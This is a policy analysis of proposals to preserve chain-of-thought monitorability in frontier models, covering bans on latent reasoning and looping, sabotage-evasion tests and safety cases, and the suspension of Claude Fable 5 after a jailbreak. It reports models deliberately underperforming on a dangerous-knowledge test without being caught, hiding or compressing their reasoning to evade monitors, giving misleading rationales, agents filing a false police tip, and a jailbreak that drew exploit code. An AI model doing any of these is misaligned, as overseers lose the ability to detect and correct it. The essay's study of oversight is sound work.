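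Showing a model's reasoning to a grader during training doesn't necessarily make the reasoning harder to monitor, because it may have little effect on the grader's scores. But OpenAI expects monitorability to degrade under enough training pressure. Nobody knows how much is enough, and Korbak and colleagues list this as an open question.

A lab can also reward properties of the reasoning other than its meaning. A length penalty lowers the model's score for a longer chain of thought, and style training rewards a particular tone or format. Labs have an obvious reason to penalize length, since every token costs money, but little is public about which labs do. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps in its written reasoning, though they offer no experiment to test this.

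Some indirect evidence comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model OpenAI released in September. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when a model's chain of thought was longer. Strongly penalizing long chains of thought during training would therefore probably make monitoring worse, even if nobody intended it to.

### Scoring only the answer

A lab can affect a model's reasoning even if it never shows that reasoning to an automated grader. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change how the model writes its reasoning. If human raters see the chain of thought next to the answer, their opinion of the reasoning may also influence their score for the answer. An automated grader trained on those scores then carries the preference into later training, even though it receives only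 the answers.

Even careful monitoring can hide a model's reasoning over several training runs. A lab may read the chain of thought to find tasks where the model cheats, then fix those tasks and train again. Because this catches only the cheating that shows up in the reasoning, it could favour models whose cheating is harder to see.

A model's reasoning may also drift away from legible English. Training mainly on human text and human ratings pushes a model to write like a person. Reinforcement learning on the answer alone removes that pressure, because any string of tokens that leads to a correct answer earns the same reward. Earlier research found that language models trained on outcomes can drift in this way, and labs are putting much more computation into such training than they used to.

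Korbak and colleagues make these arguments without measuring the effects in frontier models. UK AISI has since found something that resembles drift, though its findings don't establish the cause. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra reasoned in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, its immediate predecessor, and more often used phrases whose meaning was unclear. The testers could still generally follow its reasoning, but they had preliminary evidence that it becomes less legible later in a long task.

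Labs make reasoning models by rewarding outcomes, so the sceptic's premise that every frontier lab uses the techniques at issue fits this practice very well. A ban on it would stop every frontier lab from making reasoning models. It would also rule out scoring the answer and leaving the reasoning alone, which keeps the reasoning honest.

### Doing more without writing it down

A more capable model can do more between one token and the next, so it needs to write less down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff have studied the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought. They point out that if a model can reason at length without one, developers and monitors can't easily understand its motives or catch dangerous planning.

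UK AISI ran a test of this kind on Astra, using math competition problems. It estimated that without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the problems that take about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the figure. The institute didn't test directly whether Astra can get past a monitor.

OpenAI tested how well monitors work on Astra. In its main tests, another model acts as the monitor and has to work out something about how Astra handled a task. For instance, the researchers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint changed Astra's answer. Some monitors see only the chain of thought, some see only the actions, and some see everything.

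Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests because Astra gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the researchers' intervention had influenced. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of that to flaws in the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra.

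The system card also reports controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. A low score is reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Earlier in 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but Astra's results have made that finding out of date. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In UK AISI's own test, Astra scored 93 per cent and Sol scored 48 per cent.

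OpenAI then told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor reading the chain of thought recognised fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of Sol's. In a separate test, merely telling Astra about the monitor made the monitor less likely to catch it, although a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught it every time.

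OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing a programming job. The problems were ones Astra can't solve without written reasoning, and a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning, but that category is growing if UK AISI's estimate is roughly right.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's controllability rose. It is "fairly confident" that direct grading of the chain of thought played no significant part, and "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the rise. Controllability grew during reinforcement learning, and the increase accompanied an improvement in Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. These are the company's judgements about its own training, and an outsider would need the training records to check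 them.

If OpenAI is right, part of the decline in monitorability comes from ordinary progress. Every frontier lab is trying to build models that do more with less computation, and a law could hardly forbid that without forbidding better models.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

The most drastic practice is latent reasoning, or neuralese, where a model carries its reasoning forward as internal numbers instead of text. In the purest version, the network feeds the numbers from its top layer back in at the bottom without choosing a token. It can repeat this any number of times, so there is no fixed limit on how much it can work out before it writes anything. No frontier lab is publicly known to have released a model that works this way.

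Looping is a more modest change. A looped Transformer runs some of its layers several times before writing each token as usual. In September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) covered Astra's use of looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the reporting as alarmist. But according to Kahn, they also said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which effectively confirms that Astra uses some. The system card doesn't describe the architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much.

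Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Looping can save a lot of computing power, so competitors may copy and extend it until none of the reasoning is readable. The Frontier Model Forum's brief had advised developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can read a model's internal numbers equally well.

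The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the reaction was overdone, since looping just means using the same layers again. He cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model whose developers describe its looped design openly. It runs a stack of 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without adding any weights. An ordinary 44-layer model, which nobody has proposed banning, would do as much unreadable computation per token.

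Raschka's comparison works for a small number of loops. It is less reassuring about future models, because a lab can add loops without adding weights. It is therefore better to regulate how much computation a model can do in sequence without writing text than to regulate looping itself.

### A ban in one sentence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, which he said would need "thoughtful technical specifications". A legislator's first attempt at a ban might read:

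> A developer must not train a frontier model with a reward that depends on its chain of thought, or build one that reasons in steps people cannot read.

Both halves of the draft rule cover too much. The answer depends on the chain of thought, and the reward depends on the answer, so on a literal reading the first half forbids reinforcement learning for every reasoning model. The second half is even broader, because every neural network computes in steps that people can't read. The sceptic's premise that every frontier lab uses the techniques at issue is therefore true of this draft.

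But a more careful drafter could write:

> A developer must not calculate a reward from the text of a frontier model's chain of thought, or build a frontier model that can run more than a set number of layers in a row without writing text.

This version refers to the inputs to the reward and the depth of the network, both of which an engineer could check. It is still wrong in some cases.

| Practice | What the ban wrongly catches | What the ban misses |
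|---|---|---|
| Rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning | Rewards for valid steps, or for clear language that helps a monitor | Little, if inspectors can see how the lab calculates rewards |
| Length penalties and style training | Light trimming that leaves the reasoning informative | A hard cap on length, which shortens the reasoning without a reward based on it |
| Accidental exposure to graders | Runs where the exposure did no measurable harm | Every known case, if the law requires intent |
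| Rewarding only the answer | Nothing | Any effect that spreads to the reasoning |
| Scaling | A very deep ordinary model that monitors can still follow | Any increase in ability within the permitted depth |
| Latent reasoning and looping | A deep looped model that monitors can still follow | Looping below the limit, and text that people can't understand |

The mistake about valid steps and clear language matters most for the first half of the ban. OpenAI is looking for training methods that make a model easier to monitor without teaching it to hide things, and some of these might require rewarding the chain of thought. A ban without exceptions would block those methods. If the ban exempted rewards that improve safety, someone would have to decide which ones do, and the labs don't yet agree on that.

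If the ban applied regardless of intent, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have broken it unknowingly in training runs that produced some of their leading models. Such a rule could still be reasonable, since the law often holds companies responsible for accidents they could have prevented. OpenAI's automated search shows that a lab can check for this kind of accident. A regulator could enforce the ban by requiring such a check and penalizing only labs that don't run it or don't act on the results.

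The narrower ban suggested in the previous section would cover only training that materially reduces an overseer's ability to detect misbehaviour. It would exclude OpenAI's accidental runs, but the regulator would need an agreed way to measure the reduction. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an AI model score reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what the reader needs to reach the answer). The method is inexpensive to run, but the paper presents the scores only as proxies and calls efficient measurement of monitorability an open problem.

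The depth limit is easier to state precisely. Redwood Research has proposed a way to calculate what it calls opaque serial depth, the amount of sequential computation a system can do out of sight. Redwood considers the measure relatively crisp. An assessor can calculate it before training begins from the planned architecture, the training recipe and how the lab plans to run the model. A 22-layer stack that runs twice would count as about the same depth as 44 ordinary layers, so a lab couldn't avoid the limit by renaming its loops.

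Choosing the number is harder, because a limit near the depth of today's models might block ordinary improvements, while a generous one would permit much more hidden reasoning. No one has established a depth at which monitoring fails, and Redwood presents its measure as a complement to testing monitorability. A legislature could avoid choosing a number by forbidding only designs that let a model reason indefinitely without text. That rule would still allow looping with a fixed number of passes, and probably Astra, though a regulator would need to see OpenAI's unpublished design to be sure.

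The second premise is false for two of these practices, rewards calculated from the text of the reasoning and unbounded computation without text. A law can define both, and neither is standard at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their own grading of the reasoning as an error, and no lab is known to have released a model that does such unbounded computation. The premise holds for rewards on the answer alone and for scaling, because every lab relies on them and no definition separates the harmful cases from normal training. A law could also define a length penalty, but no evidence yet shows when such a penalty becomes harmful.

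The two practices that a law could define are apparently not what made Astra harder to monitor. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the company could have complied with the ban on both and still released a model with much the same problem. A rule requiring a minimum level of monitorability, however the lab trained the model, would at least apply to Astra.

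## Banning an architecture or testing whether a model can be monitored

A government could require that overseers be able to catch a model's misbehaviour and leave the training methods to the lab. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a standard like this in 2026 in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. A lab could use a model internally only if it had tried hard to get the model to carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected by a monitor, and the model had still failed. Hubinger thought the labs might begin with a joint statement or a transparency measure and leave a full ban for later.

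Some people who replied wanted to ban certain architectures as well. They agree with Hubinger on most of the technical facts and disagree mainly about how a company behaves after spending a lot of money on a model.

### A limit on undetected sabotage

Hubinger starts from the risk reports in which labs argue that their models are safe enough to use. He thinks the most important argument in those reports is that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. Such sabotage is hard enough that a model has to reason about it in writing, and models aren't good at controlling what they write. He objects to latent reasoning and to training against the chain of thought almost entirely because they could make this argument false.

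People who defend those techniques mostly say that models built with them could still be monitored. They argue that rewarding good reasoning might encourage a model to write more of it down, and that researchers might learn to read a model's internal numbers. Hubinger replies that if this is true, the models will pass a monitoring test. Both sides can therefore accept a rule that requires such a test, though they expect it to block different things.

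In the test, a model gets an ordinary job and a difficult, harmful side task. It succeeds if it completes the side task without a monitor of similar capability noticing anything suspicious. The monitor may use any method of inspecting the model's internals that the lab uses in practice. The test measures whether the model could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. That makes the result more useful to a regulator, since a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

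A model can pass the test either because the sabotage is too hard for it or because the monitor catches the attempt, so the standard gets harder to meet as models improve unless monitoring improves too. A lab that fails can build a better monitor and try again, or undo any change to the training or architecture that made the model's reasoning less readable. One commenter, who otherwise preferred to restrict architectures, liked that labs would have these options, having thought they would never agree to a fixed cap on capability.

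Another commenter pointed out that the proposal is still a kind of capability cap. They saw this as a strength because it would also limit the silent reasoning that comes with scaling, which a ban on a training technique wouldn't do.

The sceptic's first premise, that a rule on a technique needs a definition of the technique, doesn't apply to Hubinger's rule, which names no technique. The rule does need other definitions. It gives no pass mark, so somebody would have to decide how sophisticated the sabotage must be and how often it may go undetected. A regulator would also have to limit false alarms, since a monitor could catch all sabotage by flagging everything. Tying the monitor to the lab's normal practice helps, because no lab could work with a monitor that flagged everything.

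### Getting the model to do its best

Hubinger thinks the hardest part is probably elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model's failure at sabotage isn't reassuring if it failed only because the testers prompted it badly.

For now, he would train the model directly on sabotage tasks and reward it for finishing them without alerting the monitor. He expects current models to fail even with this training. He thinks this test is too strict in the long run, presumably because a model with enough practice could learn to beat a monitor that it would never learn to beat in normal training. He would prefer a test that puts about as much pressure on the chain of thought as the lab's ordinary training does.

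An assessor would then need to know how much pressure there had been, which the lab may not know. If an assessor had asked Anthropic before it noticed the accidents that Redwood Research collected, the company would have given the wrong answer in good faith.

The result of a test depends as much on the task as on the elicitation. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that saw everything always caught Astra doing secret mathematics, but a monitor that read only its chain of thought missed most of its deliberate mistakes on dangerous knowledge. Astra would probably pass a test based on the first task and could well fail one based on the second. Hubinger's rule concerns sophisticated sabotage, which is closer to the first task. However, asking a model to hide something is weaker elicitation than training it to, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that Astra would pass the test Hubinger proposes.

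### Whether a lab would act on a bad result

The commenter with the most detailed reply in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* prefers Hubinger's test to no commitment, but predicts that it would fail under commercial pressure. By the time a lab can run the test, its staff have put a lot of work into the model and the company has several strong reasons to ship it. Someone can always argue that the elicitation was unfair, or that the test looks nothing like real use. The commenter expects the company to settle these disputes in favour of deployment, and to have them again with every new model.

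A lab could unblock a model by improving the monitor, but staff would also have to argue about whether the improved monitor was good enough. Undoing the change to the architecture would mean repeating the training run, which is extremely expensive. The commenter expects labs to settle for something in between, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" the model's monitorability, followed by another argument about whether it worked.

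A ban on an architecture avoids much of this because it applies when engineers choose the design, before the lab has spent the money on the run. Changing the design is relatively cheap at that stage.

Hubinger answered that evidence of harm makes a practice easier to stop. Once a lab has clear results showing that a new architecture harms monitoring, its safety staff can argue for leaving it out of the next training run. He thinks it would be harder for them to get the architecture withdrawn before they had such results.

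Some events in 2026 support him. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. So labs do sometimes hold back expensive models when they have evidence of danger. But in this case the evidence was a series of break-ins at other organisations, which is much harder to explain away than a test score.

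Astra's release fits the commenter's prediction better. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in several respects, and the company released it anyway. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI can fairly reply that its tests suggested the remaining risk was largely confined to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. The commenter objects that the company with the most to gain from release is making that judgement.

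### Evidence that comes too late

The commenter also replied to Hubinger that a new architecture might make little difference at first but still change how quickly models learn to reason without writing anything down.

Suppose a lab measures the longest problem its models can usually solve silently. With the old architecture, the figure starts at 4 minutes and doubles with each generation, to 8, 16 and then 32. With the new one, it also starts at 4 but triples, to 12, 36 and then 108. The first generation shows no difference. The second reaches 12 minutes where the lab expected 8, which could be luck or better training data. The difference is obvious by the fourth, but by then the lab has built its methods and products around the new architecture.

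These numbers are invented, and the commenter offered only a rough sketch of what might happen. The commenter concludes that the best time to restrict such architectures is before labs invest heavily in them, while there is unusual political support.

UK AISI's estimate of what Astra can do without written reasoning rose suddenly and obviously, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise, if any, came from looping. That is a problem for Hubinger's answer, which depends on safety staff being able to show that a particular practice did the harm. It matters less for his rule, under which a model that fails the sabotage test stays blocked whatever the cause.

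### What a test would miss

A sabotage test covers a few kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought of in advance, while a person reading a chain of thought can notice things nobody was looking for. The same commenter therefore thinks that a lab that relied on test scores alone and ignored facts such as the model's architecture would overestimate its safety. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, an online essay, raises the related concern that it isn't clear how far these monitors can catch everything people care about.

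In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue on grounds of accountability that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They open with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

Incidents like this show why a pre-deployment test may not be enough. Probably no one had thought to test for false police tips. After something unexpected happens, investigators have to work out what the agent was trying to do, and a court may have to decide who was at fault. They need a readable record of the agent's reasoning in that case, which a good average score on a set of sabotage tasks doesn't guarantee.

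Some also argue that latent reasoning makes models more likely to scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. Hubinger's test measures whether a model can hide sabotage, so it wouldn't detect a change in how likely models are to try. If they are right, banning the architecture might prevent that change.

Another commenter questioned Hubinger's starting point, asking how labs could still claim to catch sabotage after their monitoring had failed to stop several serious incidents. The commenter thought those failures had more to do with competence. If so, the test wouldn't prevent them, because a lab can have a good monitor and still forget to run it.

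### What a ban would cost

The best candidate for a ban is unlimited latent reasoning. One participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* thought models built for it were less likely to become a problem than the gradual loss of readable reasoning, and put the chance that they would at perhaps 25 per cent. But if such models did arrive, the danger could grow much faster. A ban would insure against that, which makes sense if it has few drawbacks.

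Nobody knows how much labs would give up if regulators banned models that reason in their internal state instead of in text. That depends on how much better such models would be, and *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects considerations on both sides. A model loses a lot of information when it turns its internal state into words. But models that feed their internal state back into themselves are less efficient to train, because they have to do in sequence much of what a Transformer can do in parallel. Customers also value being able to read a model's reasoning. If these disadvantages are large enough, labs will keep building models that reason in text anyway, and they will lose almost nothing from a ban.

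*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) defines the "monitorability tax" as the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. Everyone might be better off if all the labs kept their models' reasoning readable, but each lab has to worry that a competitor will stop doing so and offer the same performance for less.

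They consider three ways to solve this problem: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Which one is needed depends on the size of the tax. If it is small, labs could probably keep a voluntary agreement. If it is large, each lab would have a strong reason to break the agreement, so governments would have to enforce the rule. An international agreement would then be needed to keep labs in countries without the rule from gaining an advantage.

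The sceptic's third premise is that a government will either waive a rule that every lab breaks or halt the field by enforcing it. No lab is known to have released a model with unlimited latent reasoning, so a ban passed now would not halt the field. But if regulators waited until several labs had switched, a ban would face the pressure the sceptic describes.

### Combining the two rules, or publishing the scores

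A government could both ban an architecture and test whether models can be monitored. The commenter who wrote the most detailed reply to Hubinger asked why a commitment couldn't cover both monitorability and architecture. The ban would remove some of the pressure on the test, because labs would have fewer hard-to-monitor models that they had already paid for and would want to defend. It would also give researchers more time to learn to read a model's internals. The test would catch the loss of monitorability that comes from scaling, which the ban wouldn't address.

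A combined rule loses one advantage of Hubinger's test. A lab that had learned to read latent reasoning would pass the test, but the architecture rule would still stop it from using the model. A legislature could address this by making the architecture rule expire unless renewed, or by letting a regulator grant exemptions once the new monitoring methods had been shown to work.

The same commenter suggested a softer version in which labs would publish how monitorable their internal models are, without having to reach a set score. A third party would approve the methods and see the unredacted results. Labs would have less reason to manipulate a score that couldn't block a release, and they could include tests that are too unreliable to serve as a pass mark. In one such test, a red team plants misaligned behaviour in a model and the lab's staff try to find it.

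People who disagree about other measures support disclosure. Hubinger named a transparency measure as a possible first step. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers refine their monitorability tests and publish the results in system cards, however large the monitorability tax is. They also want governments to start developing verification methods now, so that these are ready if a binding rule follows.

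Some of the groundwork for testing monitorability exists. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a set of tests and a common metric, and in April 2026 the researchers released most of the datasets, along with code for calculating the score. The release includes a new way of filtering test cases, because random variation dominated some of them. Two labs that filtered their cases differently could report different scores for equally monitorable models, so a regulator would have to specify one filtering method before comparing labs' scores. Labs may also train on the public test data, deliberately or by accident.

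Publishing test results also does not keep a model off the market, so it lowers the risk only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI published unflattering results about Astra, and critics used them, but the model stayed on the market.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case can combine evidence from a sabotage test, the training records and the model's design. OpenAI has begun moving towards requiring safety cases before work goes ahead. It plans to require one on monitoring for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

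OpenAI would like the whole industry to adopt something similar for training. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

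OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports from Pachocki's post that, on a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and the company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree on a limit and stay above it until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

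A limit based mainly on perplexity partly answers the worry about costly finished models, because a lab can measure perplexity during pretraining and could stop a run before it had a product to defend. But Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. Such a limit could therefore miss the stage of training when monitoring gets harder.

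The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, and other labs use different test data, so a regulator would need a shared dataset that no lab had trained on. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) points out that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

A safety case also depends on the quality of its evidence. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing safety claims, because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to game them during training. She wants companies to publish the underlying evidence first, since nobody can develop a standard from private judgements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to accept part of this. According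 to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he wants developers to agree on shared norms for evaluating models and for attacking one another's safety cases to find flaws.

### What labs and governments had adopted by December 2026

As of the start of December 2026, no lab was publicly known to have adopted Hubinger's test or a binding ban on latent reasoning, and no frontier AI law in force contained either. The EU's code of practice comes closest, since it gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what labs should report.

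OpenAI's plans for safety cases apply to its own work. The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to Pachocki's limits in either his post or the press coverage it checked. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment to develop standards and best practices. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain, but neither architecture nor monitorability appears in their headings. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei means the five as a minimum, so they don't exclude either kind of rule.

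An effort to agree on a standard across labs has suffered a setback. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns about architectures that could make models harder to understand. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had Korbak and Balesni as its lead authors. Balesni had publicly called a proposal to avoid neuralese one of the most important things the industry could do, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI's research leaders still say they agree that monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

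The closest thing to an outside check is a pilot that OpenAI agreed to in November with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI wouldn't have to act on a bad result.

### What a regulator would have to verify

Enforcing an architecture ban takes the least judgement, but it requires the information that labs guard most closely. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic gave staff of the evaluation group METR much the same access as its own employees, it told those employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff. An inspector with that access could run a sabotage test but couldn't check a ban on latent reasoning. To enforce the ban, a government would need the legal power to see designs and the security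 to keep them secret.

The sabotage test requires less information about the design and more technical skill. Testing from outside the company wouldn't be enough, because Hubinger's rule concerns models that a lab uses internally, often before it sells them. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a deal to test each other's models, but it would cover only commercially available ones, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026).

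| Option | Effect on the risk | Easiest way to evade it | Harmless practice it could block | What a regulator must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture ban | Prevents unlimited hidden reasoning, but not gains from scaling | Redesigning the model to stay just inside the definition | Latent reasoning that researchers have learned to read | The planned design, and that the lab trained and runs the model that way |
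| Sabotage test | Covers any cause of poor monitoring, but only for behaviours in the test | Weak elicitation, or a better monitor in the test than in daily use | Safe models that fail because the elicitation was too strong | How hard the testers tried, and which monitor the lab really uses |
| Both together | Covers scaling and hidden reasoning | Both kinds of evasion, with less commercial pressure behind them | Readable latent reasoning, unless the law allows exemptions | Everything in the two rows above |
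| Published scores | Depends on whether anyone acts on them | Choosing favourable tests, or training on public ones | None | The test methods and the unredacted results |
| Safety case before training continues | Can stop a run early, if the reviewer is willing to reject a weak case | A persuasive argument built on poor evidence | Depends on the reviewer | The evidence for each claim, and that the lab stops when a case fails |

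## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the United States restricted access to Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model because of a jailbreak. No government has yet enforced a rule on monitorability, and this case concerned a different kind of safeguard. If Anthropic is right that every lab's safeguards have similar weaknesses, the government held one company to a standard that no company could meet, which is one of the outcomes the sceptic predicts in the third premise.

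### From launch to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using that ability.

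Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would now need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers.

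Talks with officials followed almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

### What each side said

The government didn't publish Lutnick's letter, but two news agencies saw copies. Reuters reported that Lutnick mentioned a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he cited export laws on that subject but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs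 on top AI models*). Anthropic also said the letter contained no specific details, and that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Two days after the order, a senior official gave another reason for it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the official's view that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the flaw and damaged the government's trust. The official objected to the company's conduct, whereas the letter was about who might use the model, so a lab trying to avoid the same treatment would learn different lessons from each.

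Officials had a reasonable case for acting fast. Within days of launch, they had a working bypass of the safeguards on a model that its own developer called the best in the world at hacking. They couldn't know how much further someone might push the technique, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. But the order addressed this worry poorly, because an American criminal could also have used the jailbreak. Only Anthropic's decision to suspend access for everyone dealt with that risk.

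Anthropic had a great deal at stake when it presented its evidence. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also had eight other models try to reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

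If these tests are sound, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got elsewhere. The tests are weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but outsiders have had little information to check that claim. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and the response outsized, but acknowledges that Techzine knows very little about the specifics. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

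The most useful independent check would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate. But the public has only Anthropic's word for this. The administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

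A lack of technical knowledge, the subject of the sceptic's fourth premise, doesn't seem to have been the main problem here. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. The government had access to people who could judge the safeguards, but it hadn't said in advance what result would count as a failure.

Anthropic responded with a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So a user whose request is blocked may still get much the same result from Opus 4.8.

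### Where the classifiers draw the line

Safety classification is especially hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block everything in the first, which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. The second covers work such as developing exploits and breaking into a client's network to test its security. Professionals do this work every day, and it is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission. A classifier usually can't distinguish the two from the request, so for now Fable blocks these requests too.

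The third group leans towards defence and includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth is ordinary work such as debugging and installing security updates. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of the third group and all of the fourth, but it deliberately blocks some of both, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes it less likely that a dangerous one will. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

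The margin also explains why jailbreaks differ so much in seriousness. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor, and said that nobody had yet found a universal one.

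### What a 99 per cent classifier does

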